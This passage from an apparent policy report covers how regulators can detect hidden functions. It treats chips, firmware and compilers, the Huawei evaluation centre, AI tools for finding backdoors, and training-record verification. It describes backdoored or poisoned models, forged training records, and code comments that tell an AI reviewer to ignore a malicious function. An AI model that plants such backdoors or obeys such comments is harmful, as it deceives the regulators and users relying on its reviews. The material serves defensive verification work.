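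X-rays can show a chip's interior without removing its layers. In 2024, researchers in Switzerland imaged part of a modern commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. They had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres wide and use a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a large building. Researchers at the institute used a related method to image a 16-nanometre chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres without cutting out a sample.

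Laboratory X-ray machines are easier to get but slower. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports a scan of about 1,200 cubic micrometres of an old 130-nanometre chip that took just over ten hours. A square millimetre of circuitry 10 micrometres deep would contain more than 8,000 pieces of that size. The machine's previous detector needed about 240 hours for the same piece, and the researchers think two hours might now be enough.

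### Changes to the silicon itself

A factory can also alter what a circuit does without changing its wiring. Manufacturers give silicon its electrical properties by doping it, or adding small amounts of other elements. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that changing the doping of a few transistors could sabotage a circuit whose wiring still matched the design.

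One of their examples was a random number generator based on an Intel design. Encryption keys depend on such numbers being impossible to guess. The change let whoever made it predict the numbers far more easily, but the numbers still passed the chip's self-test and a standard set of statistical tests.

In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, which Becker and colleagues had thought a year earlier would be practically invisible to inspectors. On a chip made for the experiment, Sugawara's team could tell apart all four relevant combinations of doping. Imaging the doping requires up to 16 times as many pictures as imaging a layer of metal wiring, and Dorschel and colleagues still expect that getting pictures of consistent quality across a whole chip would be costly and difficult. An inspector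 could more realistically use the method on a few small areas where a change would do the most damage, such as the random number generator.

### Checks that leave the chip intact

Factories routinely test chips by sending in electrical signals and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. This finds manufacturing faults, but it reveals a hidden function only if the tester supplies the trigger, which is also the weakness of black-box testing of a model. A self-test circuit built into the chip doesn't solve the problem, since a saboteur can alter that too.

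Inspectors can also measure side channels, the physical by-products of computing such as power use, heat, timing and electromagnetic emissions. An extra circuit may change these slightly even while it is dormant. To detect the change, inspectors usually need a "golden chip", one they already know to be clean, for comparison. According to Becker and colleagues, the smallest circuit such comparisons can typically detect is between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the whole chip. On a chip with 336 billion transistors, an extra circuit of 30 million transistors could therefore go unnoticed. A timer that counts the seconds in 500 hours, like the one alleged in the H20, needs only 21 bits, or roughly a thousand transistors.

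Infrared imaging is a cheap way to inspect a chip that is already in a product. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, and many modern packages leave the back of the chip exposed. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, photographed chips through the back using ordinary digital cameras with the infrared filter removed. The images show details about a micrometre across, which is too coarse to see individual cells but fine enough to count memory blocks and other large parts. The regulator can check the actual chip it will use, whereas electron microscopy can only check others from the same batch.

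A chip might contain several kilobytes of extra memory that responds only to a secret sequence of commands, which a software scan would practically never find. According to Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, May 2026), infrared pictures of one 22-nanometre chip are sharp enough to rule out any extra memory block. A saboteur at the factory might still hide a few dozen bytes by enlarging an existing block. That could be enough for an encryption key, but the saboteur would also have to hide the circuitry that uses it.

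This check works because the chip's source design is public, so anyone can look up how much memory it should have. Huang points out that with a closed design, inspectors don't know what they are looking at or what to look for. A regulator that wanted to inspect an Nvidia processor with infrared would need at least a detailed floor plan from Nvidia.

### When the developer is the suspect

Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original design was trustworthy and that any tampering would happen during manufacture or transport, as did Dorschel and colleagues. This assumption excludes disloyal employees at the design company, rigged design software and malicious circuits from outside suppliers. It makes sense for a developer that wants to check its factory, so Nvidia could use these methods to find out whether TSMC had tampered with the H20.

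China's regulator suspected Nvidia, the H20's designer. If Nvidia's engineers had put a timer into the chip, the timer would be in the design file, the factory would have built it, and every cell would match. The comparison would show only that the chip matches Nvidia's design, and the regulator would still have to work out what that design does.

The regulator could start from the chip's design file, if Nvidia agreed to hand over one of its most valuable secrets, or reconstruct the circuit from pictures of every layer. The file would save years of work. It would also improve electrical testing, because software can use it to generate tests that try to exercise every circuit in the design, including any hidden one that a tester with only the chip wouldn't know about.

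Either way, the inspectors end up with a list of billions of components and have to find out what they are for. They would probably study some more closely than others. To look for a shutdown function, they could start at the circuits that control power and trace back everything that can influence them. They would certainly find conditions that can stop the chip, since processors normally slow down or switch off when they overheat. A counter of operating hours also has harmless uses, such as tracking wear. The inspectors would have to decide whether each condition that can stop the chip has a legitimate purpose, and a clever designer could make a malicious one look like a safety feature.

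Comparing chips sold in different countries would be easier. If a developer added a function only to the chips for one market, pictures of the two versions would differ, and inspectors could concentrate on the differences. But this wouldn't have helped much with the H20, because nearly all H20s went to China.

### How many chips to open

Suppose that someone altered 5% of the chips in a delivery. As with a run of clean answers from a model, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips include none of the altered ones is

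0.95ⁿ

which first falls below 5% when *n* is 59. A regulator that opens 59 random chips therefore has a 95% chance of opening at least one altered chip.

A saboteur might alter only the chips going to one ministry, and a sample from the whole country's stock could easily miss them. The regulator should therefore sample each important delivery and choose the chips itself after they arrive.

Opening an altered chip only helps if the inspectors recognise the alteration. If they recognise 70% of alterations, the share of planted changes that Puschner and colleagues found in 28-nanometre chips, they need 85 samples instead of 59. Even 85 is optimistic, because inspectors who miss an invisible swap in one chip will miss the same swap in all the others.

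Inspecting 59 chips instead of one does not help find a hidden function in the design, since every chip contains the same circuit. A regulator that mainly suspects the developer would do better to study one chip very thoroughly and use cheaper methods, such as infrared imaging, to check that the others have the same large parts.

### Reading firmware

A chip's firmware can contain a hidden function even if its circuits don't. Inspectors can sometimes get the firmware from an update file, or they can read it out of the memory chip that stores it. They get it as machine code, the numerical instructions that a processor follows. Software called a disassembler turns these into readable instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs something closer to what the programmer wrote, usually without the original names and comments. Inspectors can then look for code that checks a date, a location or a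 counter, and for commands that the documentation doesn't mention.

This kind of work has exposed what appears to be a real hidden function. In 2023 the Polish security group Dragon Sector reported that software in trains made by Newag, a train manufacturer, could disable the trains after they had stood at rival companies' repair workshops. Newag denied responsibility. The group began investigating because trains would not start after servicing, so it knew something was wrong and roughly where to look.

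The security company Quarkslab had no such clue when it examined the MJA1, a security chip in cameras made by the Chinese company Xiaomi. It copied the firmware of two devices that contain the chip and identified nine commands the devices can send to it. It then tried all 256 possible command numbers and found two more. One writes to an area for user data. The other always returned an error code that Quarkslab could not explain. This command may be a factory test, an unfinished feature or something worse. Quarkslab found no obvious flaw in how the chip handled commands, but it could not examine the chip's own firmware because the devices could not read it.

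AI processors present the same problem on a larger scale, because makers often encrypt and sign their firmware. A digital signature stops the device from running firmware that the maker has not approved, so inspectors can read firmware that is only signed, but they can't replace it with a version they trust more. Encryption stops them from reading it, because the key is inside the chip. Both measures protect customers against criminals, so their presence is not suspicious, but they also protect a dishonest maker from inspection.

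If the firmware is encrypted, giving the regulator the decryption key is better than giving it a readable copy, which might differ from what the devices run. With the key, the regulator can decrypt the shipped file itself. That file usually omits the processor's first instructions, because they are built into its circuitry, so inspectors have to recover them from the silicon or rely on the maker's account of them.

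### AI tools for compiled programs

Reading machine code takes skilled people a long time, and AI could greatly reduce that time. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* describes BinaryAudit, a test that the Polish company developed with Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector. They hid backdoors and time bombs in real programs of around 40 megabytes. AI agents then had to find them without the source code, using the same tools as human experts.

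When Quesma published its results in February 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the earlier Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 has since fallen to second in an updated ranking of 26 models, and these scores will probably keep going out of date quickly.

According to Quesma, Opus 4.6 also frequently flagged safe programs as dangerous. Suppose a tool catches 49% of hidden functions and wrongly flags 20% of clean programs. If the regulator initially puts the chance of a hidden function at 5%, an alarm raises it only to about 11%, and a clean result lowers it to about 3%. A human expert therefore has to check each alarm, which is much less work than reading the whole program if the tool shows where the suspicious code is.

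Developers can also obfuscate their code to make it harder to read. In 2026, after a customer said that AI had made obfuscation pointless, Quarkslab asked AI agents to recover hidden text from a series of programs with increasingly strong protection. It concluded that the customer was mostly wrong. Better AI tools will therefore help inspectors, but a developer can run them on its own code first, as it can run the published scanners on its own models.

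### Watching and isolating a device

Inspectors can monitor a product without taking it apart by placing a recorder between it and the network to log where it connects, when, and how much data it sends. Encryption usually hides the content, but an unexplained connection to an unknown server is still suspicious. A log with no such connections is less conclusive, because a hidden function may be dormant or may hide data in traffic that looks normal.

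The recorder also misses anything that travels by another route. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American officials were reassessing the risk from Chinese-made energy equipment after inspectors found unexplained communication devices in some solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels for the grid. Some batteries reportedly contained undocumented cellular radios, which could let someone bypass the owner's firewall. But the report relied on two anonymous sources, and Reuters could not determine how many products the inspectors had examined. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025) that the report contained few facts and a lot of innuendo. Radios are also common in such equipment, often for remote monitoring. To show that one was a backdoor, investigators would need to publish the equipment model, the part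 and preferably what the radio sent.

Later that year, Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, published the results of a more informative test. It took a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL into an underground mine, where outside signals could not interfere. Ruter found that Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

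Ruter found a capability but did not report any attempt to misuse it. Remote updates are common in modern vehicles, and Yutong could have the same access for ordinary reasons. The test was still useful because Ruter learned which connection it had to control. It can do this without knowing what Yutong intends. Ruter said it could disconnect the bus from the network and delay incoming signals to examine updates before they arrived.

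A data centre operator can block all outside connections or allow only a short list, because the AI processors normally reach the internet only through the servers that contain them. This stops remote commands from reaching a backdoor and stops the backdoor from sending data out, even if nobody finds it. The operator loses remote support and has to bring in updates by hand after inspecting them. A hidden function can still get in through an update that the inspectors misunderstand.

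Isolating a chip does not stop a timer from triggering a hidden function, and it could even activate a function that shuts the chip down after too long without contact with the maker. To look for such functions, a regulator can isolate a few chips early, set their clocks forward and run them day and night before the rest enter service. These chips would reach 500 hours of operation in three weeks, but they would need more than two years to trigger a timer set to 20,000 hours.

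## Source code disclosure and rebuilding from source

Inspectors who read firmware as machine code lack the names and comments its programmers used. A developer can spare them most of this difficulty by handing over the source code, the text the programmers wrote. The regulator then has to read it, possibly millions of lines, and confirm that the devices run a program built from it. Britain spent about ten years trying to do both with Huawei equipment.

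### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its yearly budget. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, later took over the government's role and had the final say on which products the centre examined.

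The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 a year later. They needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they received it, which typically took six months. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and another in 2018, and all four had to leave. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), British security teams approved the centre's new building for this sensitive work, and Huawei's head office approved it to hold all of the company's source code.

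The oversight board dates from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from the government, Huawei and the phone companies. All the members, including Huawei's representatives, agreed to the reports of 2018 to 2021, so the criticism in them is hard to dismiss as British propaganda.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report*, published in 2015, concluded that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. By 2018 the board could offer only "limited assurance" of this. Its *Annual Report 2018* explains that nobody could trace the source code the centre examined through to the programs running on British networks.

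### From source to binary

A processor can't run source code directly. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code and saves the result in a file called a binary. The binary depends on the source, the version of the compiler and its settings, such as how hard it should try to make the program fast. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, compiler and settings gets exactly the same binary. A regulator can then check a product in five steps:

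1. The developer hands over the complete source code, including other people's components and the scripts that control the build.
2. It specifies the exact compiler, other tools and settings.
3. The regulator builds the program on a clean machine of its own.
4. It copies the binary from a device in service and computes a checksum of that file and of the one it built.
5. If the checksums match, the files are the same, and the inspectors have been reading the right source code.

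Many builds fail this check for innocent reasons. Some compilers write the time into the binary, so two builds a second apart have different checksums. The regulator also can't reproduce the developer's digital signature without the key, so it must remove the signature before comparing. HCSEC therefore aimed for "binary equivalence", which allows differences that someone can explain. The regulator has to examine each explanation carefully, because changing a single number might activate a hidden function.

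As the HCSEC Oversight Board pointed out, matching a binary to its source code gives no assurance about the quality or security of either.

### Why the assurance stayed limited

HCSEC first tried to match binaries to source code in 2011. The attempt failed because a team at Huawei's head office had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. When Huawei delivered the code again in 2017, every new package contained more than before, which meant the centre had spent years reading incomplete code. The board did not accuse Huawei of withholding anything to deceive it.

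By the 2018 report, the centre and Huawei had repeatably rebuilt one product, a device for broadband networks. British operators could not install that version because it depended on versions of other software that their networks could not use.

Huawei's build process was the main obstacle. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some of its compilers could give different results for the same input, and components with the same version number differed significantly. HCSEC had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time. In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported limited confidence that Huawei itself understood what was in any given build, so even an honest denial of hidden functions from Huawei would have been weak evidence.

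The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* recorded better results. HCSEC had verified eight product builds, which gave the NCSC confidence that the centre had inspected those products. But each match still came from a special project for Britain, not from Huawei's routine work, so the NCSC doubted that the results would last. Huawei promised binary equivalence for official releases of all its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

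According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei provided eight builds that met the standard during 2020, but the report doesn't make clear whether these were in addition to the earlier eight. It is also unclear whether Huawei kept its promise. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had stopped publishing the reports after 2021, and TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the government has since ended the oversight committee.

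### Thompson's compiler

Even if the rebuilt program exactly matches the developer's version, it could still contain hidden functions if the regulator built it with a compiler that the developer supplied. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson described a compiler with two secret additions. The first recognised the Unix login program and inserted code that accepted a secret password. The login program's source did not contain this code, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the addition.

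The second addition solved that problem for the attacker. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use the existing version to build the next one. When Thompson's compiler recognised its own source code, it inserted both additions into the new compiler. The attacker could then delete them from the source, so nobody could find them there, but every later compiler built this way would still contain them.

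If a regulator rebuilds a product with a compiler that inserts a backdoor, the checksums match because the shipped and rebuilt binaries contain the same backdoor. Thompson concluded that reading source code, however carefully, can't protect anyone who relies on untrusted tools.

### Diverse double-compiling

Computer scientist David A. Wheeler's 2005 paper and 2009 thesis, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, develop a way to detect this kind of trap. To use it, the regulator needs the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler from somewhere else.

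Suppose that, according to its source, the suspect compiler translates "double this number" as an addition, *x* + *x*. The second compiler translates it as a shift, which moves the number's binary digits one place to the left and gives the same answer. The suspect compiler also has to double a number somewhere in its own work. The regulator takes three steps:

1. It compiles the suspect's source code with the second compiler. The result, X1, doubles its own numbers by shifting, because the second compiler built it. But X1 follows the suspect's source code, so it translates doubling in other programs as addition.
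2. It compiles the same source code again, this time with X1. The result, X2, doubles its own numbers by addition.
3. It compares X2 with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

| Compiler | How it doubles its own numbers | How it translates doubling | Contains the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | Shift | Addition | No |
| X2 | Addition | Addition | No |
| Suspect, if honest | Addition | Addition | No |
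| Suspect, if rigged | Addition | Addition | Yes |

If the suspect compiler was built with itself, it will be identical to X2 unless it has been rigged with extra code.

The method assumes that the regulator has the suspect compiler's complete source and that the second compiler can translate it correctly. It also assumes that compiling the same input twice gives the same output, and that the computer running the test does not tamper with the result. The second compiler must not contain the same trap, but it can have other faults, or even a different trap, since these would normally cause a mismatch rather than a false pass.

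Wheeler tested the method on GCC, a large and widely used compiler, using an Intel compiler as the second compiler, and the binaries matched. The method also exposed a small rigged compiler for the programming language Lisp, taken from earlier work by the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk. In an earlier test on another small compiler, ordinary bugs caused mismatches, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove sabotage.

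This is the clearest case in which a regulator can replace the developer's tool with its own. In the first section's example, one guilty developer in five rigged a tool that every check relied on, so suspicion could never fall below about 1%. If only one in a hundred of those developers could also plant the same trap in the regulator's second compiler, that lower limit would fall to about 0.01%. Two governments could also run the test separately, each using a compiler it trusts.

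This test would be harder to do for an AI chip. The maker usually supplies the main compiler for its own chips and may keep the source secret, and few competitors produce an alternative. The test also covers only the compiler. The regulator still has to read the product's source code, because a hidden function written there will appear in every correct build.

### What the readers found

In 2018, HCSEC's staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. The number reported rose significantly in 2019. In the software of one 4G base station, they found 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. A later release had only six copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some from 2006.

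They also found code that could mislead a reader. Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe versions of functions that copy data in memory. But some lines in the source redefined a safe function's name so that it ran an unsafe function. Someone who read only the main program would see the safe name and approve the code. The HCSEC Oversight Board thought some developers might have been hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

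One incident in 2019 looked even more like sabotage. HCSEC found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and Huawei's repair added a command that switched off a whole layer of protective checks. A reviewer who didn't know the command's history could easily have mistaken it for a backdoor. The NCSC blamed poor repair procedures and what the HCSEC Oversight Board called "a complete lack of security awareness".

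The NCSC said in both the 2019 and 2020 reports that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It saw them as failures of basic engineering that many attackers could exploit. This judgement is reasonable because flaws that anyone can exploit are poor evidence of a hidden function, as with DeepSeek's weak safeguards. But it covers only the defects the centre found and does not establish that Huawei's products had no hidden functions, particularly as the centre could not show that, for most products, the code it read was the code in use.

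Source code alone often can't show what a programmer intended. In 2003 someone broke into a server and added two lines to a copy of the source code for the Linux operating system. The lines looked like a routine check for invalid options, but they used one equals sign where a comparison needs two, so a program that supplied an unusual combination of options would have gained full control of the computer. Developers noticed the change because it had no matching record in the main archive. If a trusted programmer had submitted the same lines, they could have passed for a typing error.

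### What readers can miss

Most products contain too much code for people to read closely. At 200 lines an hour, ten million lines would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 30 working years. HCSEC relied on software that scanned all the code and helped its analysts decide where to look.

A hidden function may also be in files that reviewers don't think to read. In 2024 an engineer noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, and discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used by many Linux systems. The attacker, who had spent years gaining trust within the project, hid most of the backdoor in files that looked like test data. A script that helped activate it was in the official release package but not in the public source repository that reviewers would normally read. Rebuilding from the release package would have reproduced the backdoor.

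A regulator can estimate how many flaws its source code reviewers miss by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws and the other finds 80, with 40 flaws on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so its 80 are probably about 40% of a total of 200. Together the teams have found 140, so about 60 remain. This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Someone who hides a function will try to make it harder to find than an ordinary mistake, so this method can't reliably estimate how many hidden functions remain.

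### AI reviewers

AI tools can read far more code than people can. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such tools in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams' automated systems searched 54 million lines of real software in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to DARPA, the systems found 86% of these flaws, up from 37% in the semi-finals a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

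The best tools have improved since then, but the contest measured a somewhat different skill from the one a regulator needs. A tool can find many ordinary flaws by feeding a program strange inputs until it crashes. A timer that shuts a chip down after 500 hours doesn't crash anything and may contain no programming error. To recognise it, the reviewer has to understand that the product has no good reason to behave that way. Quesma's BinaryAudit is closer to this task because it includes backdoors and time bombs, but its AI agents worked without source code and would probably do better with it.

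A dishonest developer can also use source code to influence an AI reviewer. A comment might describe a suspicious function as a safety feature, or contain instructions to ignore it. The regulator can remove the comments and rename the functions, then repeat the review and investigate any findings that change. As with other evaluation tools, the regulator should avoid using an AI model from the company or country under suspicion.

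### The developer's objection

A developer that hands over its source code reveals its trade secrets to a foreign state and makes it easier for that state to find flaws in the developer's products. The state could use these flaws to attack other customers before the developer can fix them. Better AI reviewers increase this risk because they find usable flaws faster.

Britain's arrangement shows that the concern is reasonable. From 2012 HCSEC normally reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but in rare cases of national significance Huawei could receive the full details later. The HCSEC Oversight Board disclosed that this happened in 2019 and said that such delays gave Britain time to assess the problem and protect itself. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which also gathers foreign intelligence, and Huawei could not verify that the agency had used the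 extra time only for defence. An American company would have a similar worry in China, where rules in force since 2021 require makers to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days.

Several safeguards could reduce the risk:

- Reviewers work in a secure building where the developer can help to ensure that no copies leave. Kaspersky and TikTok have also offered outsiders supervised access to source code.
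- The regulator reports every flaw to the developer immediately, or after a short delay that both sides have agreed in advance.
- The reviewers work for a body that has no role in espionage, and the developer can see which files they open.

Reviewers need to build the code themselves, because reading it on a screen doesn't let them show that it matches the product. The developer can allow this without letting the source leave the room, since the reviewers only need to take away a checksum, which reveals practically nothing about the code. They would still need to trust the computer in the room, because a rigged one could display clean source and compile something else. If the regulator brings its own computer, the developer risks having its code secretly copied.

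### Each update reopens the question

A match between source and binary holds only for the version checked. Each time the developer updates the firmware or a driver, the regulator needs new evidence for the new binary. The NCSC wanted HCSEC to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years, but a product can change many times in that period.

Huawei made this harder by maintaining several versions of the same product. In 2019 HCSEC had to examine five versions of one 5G base station for four British operators, and the patches changed large parts of the software. Huawei said the versions all belonged to a global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this, so it could not rely on tests of Huawei products in other countries.

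With reproducible builds, the regulator can check automatically that each update matches its source, and reviewers can concentrate on the lines that changed. They also have to consider how those lines affect the existing code, since an update can activate a hidden function that was already there. The regulator must work quickly, because delaying a security update leaves its own systems exposed. A sensible compromise is to install urgent repairs on a few isolated machines first and to insist that the developer keep such repairs small and separate from new features.

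American sanctions on Huawei forced a much larger change. In May 2019 the United States put the company on a trade blacklist, and it later added Huawei's British subsidiary, which included HCSEC. New rules in May 2020 restricted the use of American technology in making chips that Huawei had designed. They also appeared to stop Huawei from sending affected equipment, designs and binaries to its own evaluation centre. In July the NCSC concluded that its strategy for managing the risk from Huawei was not viable while these restrictions continued.

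Huawei moved the centre to a separate company in November 2020, which could solve the problem of access. But the NCSC was also worried about the equipment itself, because Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' processors or make chips largely without American technology. In the second case, the equipment would come from "unknown and untested tools", which the centre would also have to examine. The NCSC thought it might be impossible to gain confidence in the result.

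It therefore advised operators not to use the redesigned 5G equipment. It allowed Huawei to keep supplying fibre broadband equipment for a short period, subject to consultation, because Britain had only one other major supplier. It also advised against rapidly removing all existing Huawei equipment, because it thought doing so would be riskier than keeping the equipment. The government decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that the new technical advice did not reflect any change in Britain's view of China's intentions.

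A third country had weakened Britain's evidence about a Chinese product, even though no one had found a new fault in the product. Something similar could happen to a Chinese review of an American AI chip, because US export rules can cover technical information as well as chips. Even if Nvidia were willing to show the regulator its source code, it might still need permission from the US government.

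### Open weights are closer to a binary

Developers often describe a model as "open source" when they publish only its weights and the short program needed to run it. The weights are closer to a binary than to source code. The training data and training program correspond to the source code, and training corresponds roughly to compiling. Anyone with the weights can run, change and test the model, as a customer can with a binary, but can't read the weights to find out what the developer put into the training.

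Rebuilding a model to check it is also much harder than rebuilding firmware. Retraining a leading model would cost many millions of dollars, and an honest attempt would probably not produce weights with the same checksum. Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can matter. A computer that keeps about 16 significant digits gets 0 for (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶, because rounding drops the 1, but gets 1 for (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1. Training divides huge sums among many processors, and unless the developer strictly controls the order, small differences build up until the weights no longer match.

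Wheeler's method has no close equivalent for models either. It relies on the fact that two correct compilers can produce different binaries that do the same thing, whereas two training methods produce models that behave differently in many small ways. Models do have a version of Thompson's problem, because developers often use one model to write or select the training data for the next. Data that looks harmless can pass on a hidden trait, so an inspector might read all of the new model's data and still miss something that came from the old model. A regulator would therefore need training records for both models, which companies rarely publish even when they publish the weights.

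## Records of how a model was trained

A regulator that can't rebuild a whole model can still check its training piece by piece, if the developer kept a detailed enough record.

### What a complete record contains

Training starts from random weights and changes them slightly at each step, using a new batch of data. To repeat a step, an inspector needs:

- the weights before the step, and the optimizer state, a set of running averages that helps determine the size of each change
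- the batch of data
- the training program, its settings and its random seeds
- the weights after the step, for comparison

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights and optimizer state. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers save one at every step, but warn that this would probably create major storage bottlenecks. The company Gensyn faced this problem with Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, which Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues describe in *OPEN-1B* (2026). One checkpoint is about 16 gigabytes, so saving all 80,957 steps would have required about 1.3 petabytes. Gensyn instead released a checkpoint for every hundredth step, about 13 terabytes in all, and a checksum for every step.

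Developers then fine-tune the model on example conversations and people's ratings of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a program or another model scores the results. The record must include the ratings, the scoring system and the answers it scored. These later stages deserve particular attention because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, companies probably check this data less carefully than text from the public web.

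Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to record where the data came from. For a web page, this means its address and the date of collection, and for synthetic data, the model that wrote each example. Developers should log every filter and edit they applied to the data.

### Committing to the data

A dishonest developer could write a clean record after training. To prevent this, the regulator can ask for a cryptographic commitment before training starts. The developer computes a checksum for each document, then repeatedly combines the checksums in pairs until one short number remains. It gives this number to the regulator and keeps the documents.

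If the developer later changes any document, the final number no longer matches. The developer can also prove that one document belongs to the dataset without showing the others, which takes only about 29 checksums for Open-1B's 332 million documents.

But the developer could commit to one dataset and train on another. To find out, someone has to repeat some of the training.

### Rerunning random segments

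A segment is the training between two saved checkpoints. The inspector loads the first checkpoint, trains it on the declared data and compares the result with the second checkpoint. Rerunning every segment would take as much computing as the original training, so the inspector reruns only a random sample.

Suppose the developer altered 1% of the segments. The chance that 300 random segments include at least one of these is

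1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the developer altered only one of 10,000 segments, an inspector who repeats 300 of them has a 3% chance of selecting the altered one. The developer must not know which segments will be repeated until it has committed to its record, so the two sides could then draw them using jointly generated random numbers.

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed this kind of check for a different purpose, to let a company prove that it had trained a model and not stolen it. The company saves checkpoints and the order of its data during training, and a verifier recomputes some of the steps. Jia and colleagues argued that a thief would need at least as much computing to fake the record as to train the model.

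Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described a way to fake a training record with less computation. The forger invents a series of checkpoints that ends with the stolen weights, then makes small changes to training examples until each checkpoint seems to lead to the next. A verifier who reruns a step finds a match, even though the training never happened.

A dishonest developer could use a forged training record to present a poisoned model as the product of harmless data. The developer would also be harder to stop than a thief, because it could still benefit from a forgery that took a lot of resources to make.

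### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter standard. A proof-of-training-data should expose a false record even if the forger spends more computing than the original training took. Their method has five steps:

1. The developer combines the checksums of all its training examples, plus a number of its choice, into a seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one example changes both, so the developer can't tailor examples to weights it has already seen.
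2. The developer trains the model and gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
3. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has just learned the data declared for it. Models predict a text unusually well immediately after training on it, and this effect then fades.
4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and looks for unusual jumps.
5. It reruns any suspicious segments and a few random ones, and checks that the results are close to the recorded weights.

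The third step uses a measure called the loss, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. For an example *d* and weights *W*, the memorisation score is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*

The score should jump at the checkpoint that follows *d* in the record. The verifier needs predictions for four samples, each 1% the size of the training data, and predicting a text takes about a third as much computation as training on it. The test therefore adds only about 1.3% to the computation used for training, not counting reruns.

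Choi and colleagues tried several forgeries on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights. In one, they joined the start of one training run to the end of another. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data. When they filled the gap with averages of the two models, the abrupt change disappeared, but the averaged checkpoints failed the memorisation test.

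Undeclared data is harder to detect, because a verifier can't test whether a model has memorized text that the verifier doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights moved noticeably further than usual, and a rerun confirmed the difference. But a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. They say the method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data during training, so nobody can compute the checksums in advance.

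### Exact repetition

Choi and colleagues have to accept small differences between the record and the rerun because of rounding. This tolerance lets a dishonest developer make small changes to the weights, and they acknowledge that such changes could carry a backdoor.

Gensyn made every calculation in Open-1B's training repeatable to the last bit, so anyone repeating it doesn't need to allow for small differences in the results. Its software adds and rounds numbers in the same order and way each time, and derives each random number from the seed and a fixed position. A training step gives the same result on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. A regulator that suspects the chips as well as the model can therefore repeat the training on another company's hardware.

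The original run took 48 Nvidia processors about 28 days. At that speed, one processor would need about a day and a half to repeat a hundred steps. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors each check a few steps until together they cover the whole run.

The main drawback is that training was about five times slower than with standard software. Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a similar model, and Open-1B scored lower on most benchmarks. The method also relies on Gensyn's proprietary software library. If someone had rigged the library, the original and the rerun could contain the same fault, much as Thompson's compiler would corrupt both copies of a program, so a suspicious regulator would want to write its own version of the library.

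Repeating training is easier on the same type of hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made its training calculations repeatable with little loss of speed, mainly to help its engineers find faults. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), two open-source projects have made reinforcement learning fully reproducible. A developer could commit to each batch of answers as the model produces it, which would partly fill the gap that Choi and colleagues left.

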